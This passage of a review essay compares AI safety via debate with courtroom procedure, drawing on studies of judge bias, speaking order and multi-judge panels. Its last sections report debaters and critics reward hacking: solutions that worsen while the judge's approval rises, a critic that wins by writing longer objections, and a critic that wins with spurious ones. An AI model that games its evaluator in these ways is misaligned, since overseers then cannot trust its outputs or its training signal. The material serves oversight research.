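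Michael and colleagues did not find that debate brought out more evidence than consultancy. Consultants quoted 402 characters of new text per round, and the two debaters together quoted 362. The researchers suggest that debaters need fewer quotations because the judge can believe a claim that the opponent fails to refute. This resembles Shin's inference from silence and depends on a competent opponent. In 46 per cent of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) likewise found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

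Lind and colleagues also found that two partisans make a weak case look stronger than it is, and limiting a debate's length can make this worse. In Kovařík and Carey's *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), debaters take turns revealing true facts to a judge, who updates correctly on each fact but ignores the debaters' reasons for choosing it. If the answer depends on no more facts than each debater has turns, the honest debater can reveal them all and the judge reaches the truth. If it depends on even one more, the result can be completely wrong.

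Suppose a car was roadworthy only if ten parts were all sound. All ten were sound, but the judge thinks each was as likely to be faulty as not. If the honest debater has five turns, he can show that five parts were sound. The judge still puts the chance that the car was roadworthy at 1 in 32, because the other five parts are unknown, so the opponent can win by talking about something else. A trial can continue until the court has heard about all ten parts, but training an AI system requires many quick verdicts.

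### Style, length and speaking order

Pennington and Hastie changed mock jurors' verdicts by rearranging the same facts. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetorical tricks can also change a judge's verdict in an AI debate. In debates over four detective stories with known culprits, one AI accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to lean on information the judge had heard early, commit logical fallacies, use technical jargon, or run longer. The longer speeches also contained an extra reason, so they differed in more than style.

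Each of 369 participants judged one debate. The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. Estimates for single techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant, partly because only a fraction of the participants saw each one.

This figure probably overstates the effect in a real debate, for two reasons. First, the researchers tried each manipulated debate on six AI models before showing it to people, and kept it only if the trick won over at least one model and drove none away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The participants therefore saw only tricks that had already worked on an AI. Second, the researchers left the opponent's speeches as they were in the original debate, so nobody pointed out the fallacy or the padding. In a real debate the opponent could do this, which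 is how debate is supposed to work.

The 88 participants who identified the manipulated side without help chose it 48 per cent of the time, while the others chose it 63 per cent of the time. An opponent who exposed the trick might make everyone less likely to choose that side, though the people who noticed it may simply have been better judges.

If both debaters used such tricks, the effects might cancel, as they did in Pennington and Hastie's experiment, but only if the tricks helped true and false answers equally. A fallacy, for example, may be more useful to a debater who has no good argument.

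Speaking order may matter too. Liu and colleagues found that judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the true side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. But the true side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the stories where it spoke first may have been easier. The AI judge in Carro and colleagues' 2025 paper favoured the second speaker instead. The legal experiments on order conflict in the same way.

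Kovařík and Carey propose measuring how much the result of an AI debate depends on who speaks last, and distrusting the debate if reversing the order makes a significant difference. A court can't try the same defendant twice to see whether the order of speeches mattered, but a supervisor can easily run an AI debate again.

### What an AI judge already knows

German judges who had read an incriminating file convicted more readily in the Mannheim experiments. An AI judge's counterpart to that file is its training data, which may already contain the answer. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 study, AI judges without special instructions mostly started with high accuracy, probably for this reason. Debate then had mixed effects. GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79, which could be chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72 to 48.

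Prior knowledge that is mostly correct makes an AI judge more accurate, but the judge then adds little to the debate. It may also share the debaters' false beliefs if they learned from similar data. The researchers imitated this problem by instructing some judges to hold a false general belief. Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 hold on to its belief whether it was true or false. Its accuracy rose from 91.4 to 93.4 per cent with a true belief and fell from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent with a false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, but with a false belief its accuracy rose only from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent.

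This resembles the perseverance effect that Schünemann described in judges. However, the models were told to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough, so a model that kept its false belief may have been following the first instruction. AI judges with human-like personas did much better in Rahman and colleagues' study, where they were right 78.5 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1 per cent for people.

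Using several AI judges helped only when the judges differed. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on an answer, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49 to 44 per cent. Without this requirement, a copy that alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8 per cent of the time, while a copy that alone had the wrong answer gave it up 17.7 per cent of the time. Discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 per cent in panels of seven that mixed both models and personas, so either could explain the improvement. France's abandoned panels of three investigating judges would have had a weakness similar to that of the identical copies.

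Voudouris, Witte and Akata reach a related conclusion theoretically in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026), which Carro and colleagues summarise. A dishonest debater could win by exploiting judges' systematic errors. A diverse jury may reduce this risk, but adding jurors won't help if they all share the same bias.

Other theorists work on the rules of the debate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a protocol in which a debater can win by being honest on each individual question, whatever the opponent does. An earlier protocol guaranteed only that trained debaters would be honest on all but a small fraction of questions. Both results concern a formal game, and the experiments with human judges show that its conditions may be hard to meet in practice.

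### Debaters who train against the judge

A lawyer may appear before a particular judge a few times a year, but an AI system in training can argue before the same judge many thousands of times and learn what that judge likes. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system learns to score well without doing the task well.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on hard maths problems, with a weaker AI as the judge. In the simpler version, the model wrote a solution and the judge's approval was its reward. The reward kept rising while the solutions got worse. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic who argued that the solution was wrong, and whatever reward the solver lost went to the critic. The judge stayed reliable for much longer.

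Accuracy with debate peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without it, and held up better as training went on. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent. The stability matters more than the small gain in peak accuracy, because supervisors who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training. An even weaker judge was easier to exploit, but letting the solver reply to the critic made up for this. The reply has the same function as the redirect examination that Fluet and Lanzi recommend.

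These results depended on a word limit for the critic. In preliminary runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge preferred long arguments. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably produce this kind of exploitation unless designers restrict the players. Limits of up to 150 words prevented it, but they also stopped the critic from explaining subtle mistakes. Courts face a similar problem when they limit lawyers' time.

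Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solver also became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues used stronger models and harder problems, and trained the whole model, so it is hard to say why the results diverged. Both experiments used maths, where a judge can check a step in the argument. A critic might exploit the judge more easily on questions like the pedestrian's memory of a traffic light.

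### Choosing which verdicts to trust

A court that knows its judge exaggerates the odds of guilt can raise the standard of proof to compensate. An AI supervisor can do the same, but can also discard unclear debates and train only on the others, whereas a court has to decide every case.

Carro and colleagues tested the effect of keeping only their human judges' more confident judgments. Across all judgments, 61.3 per cent were right. Among those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75 per cent were right, but these made up only 27.6 per cent of the total. People may also feel surest about the easiest questions, where they need the least help.

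Judges' confidence is also a poor guide to their accuracy. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges who were at least 95 per cent sure after a human debate were right only 88 per cent of the time. Rahman and colleagues assessed judges' confidence with the Brier score, where lower is better and always answering "50 per cent" would earn 0.25. Judges scored 0.335 after hearing a single adviser and 0.231 after a debate, so debate made their confidence more reliable but only slightly better than always answering "50 per cent".

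A higher threshold may not keep correcting for a judge's overconfidence, because training changes the arguments that the judge hears. In the simpler version of Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the judge was the same model throughout, yet its verdicts became less reliable as the solver learned to please it. A threshold that was strict enough at the start of training could therefore be too low by the end. To find out, the supervisor would have to keep testing the judge on questions with known answers, and those questions may be easier than the ones that made debate necessary.
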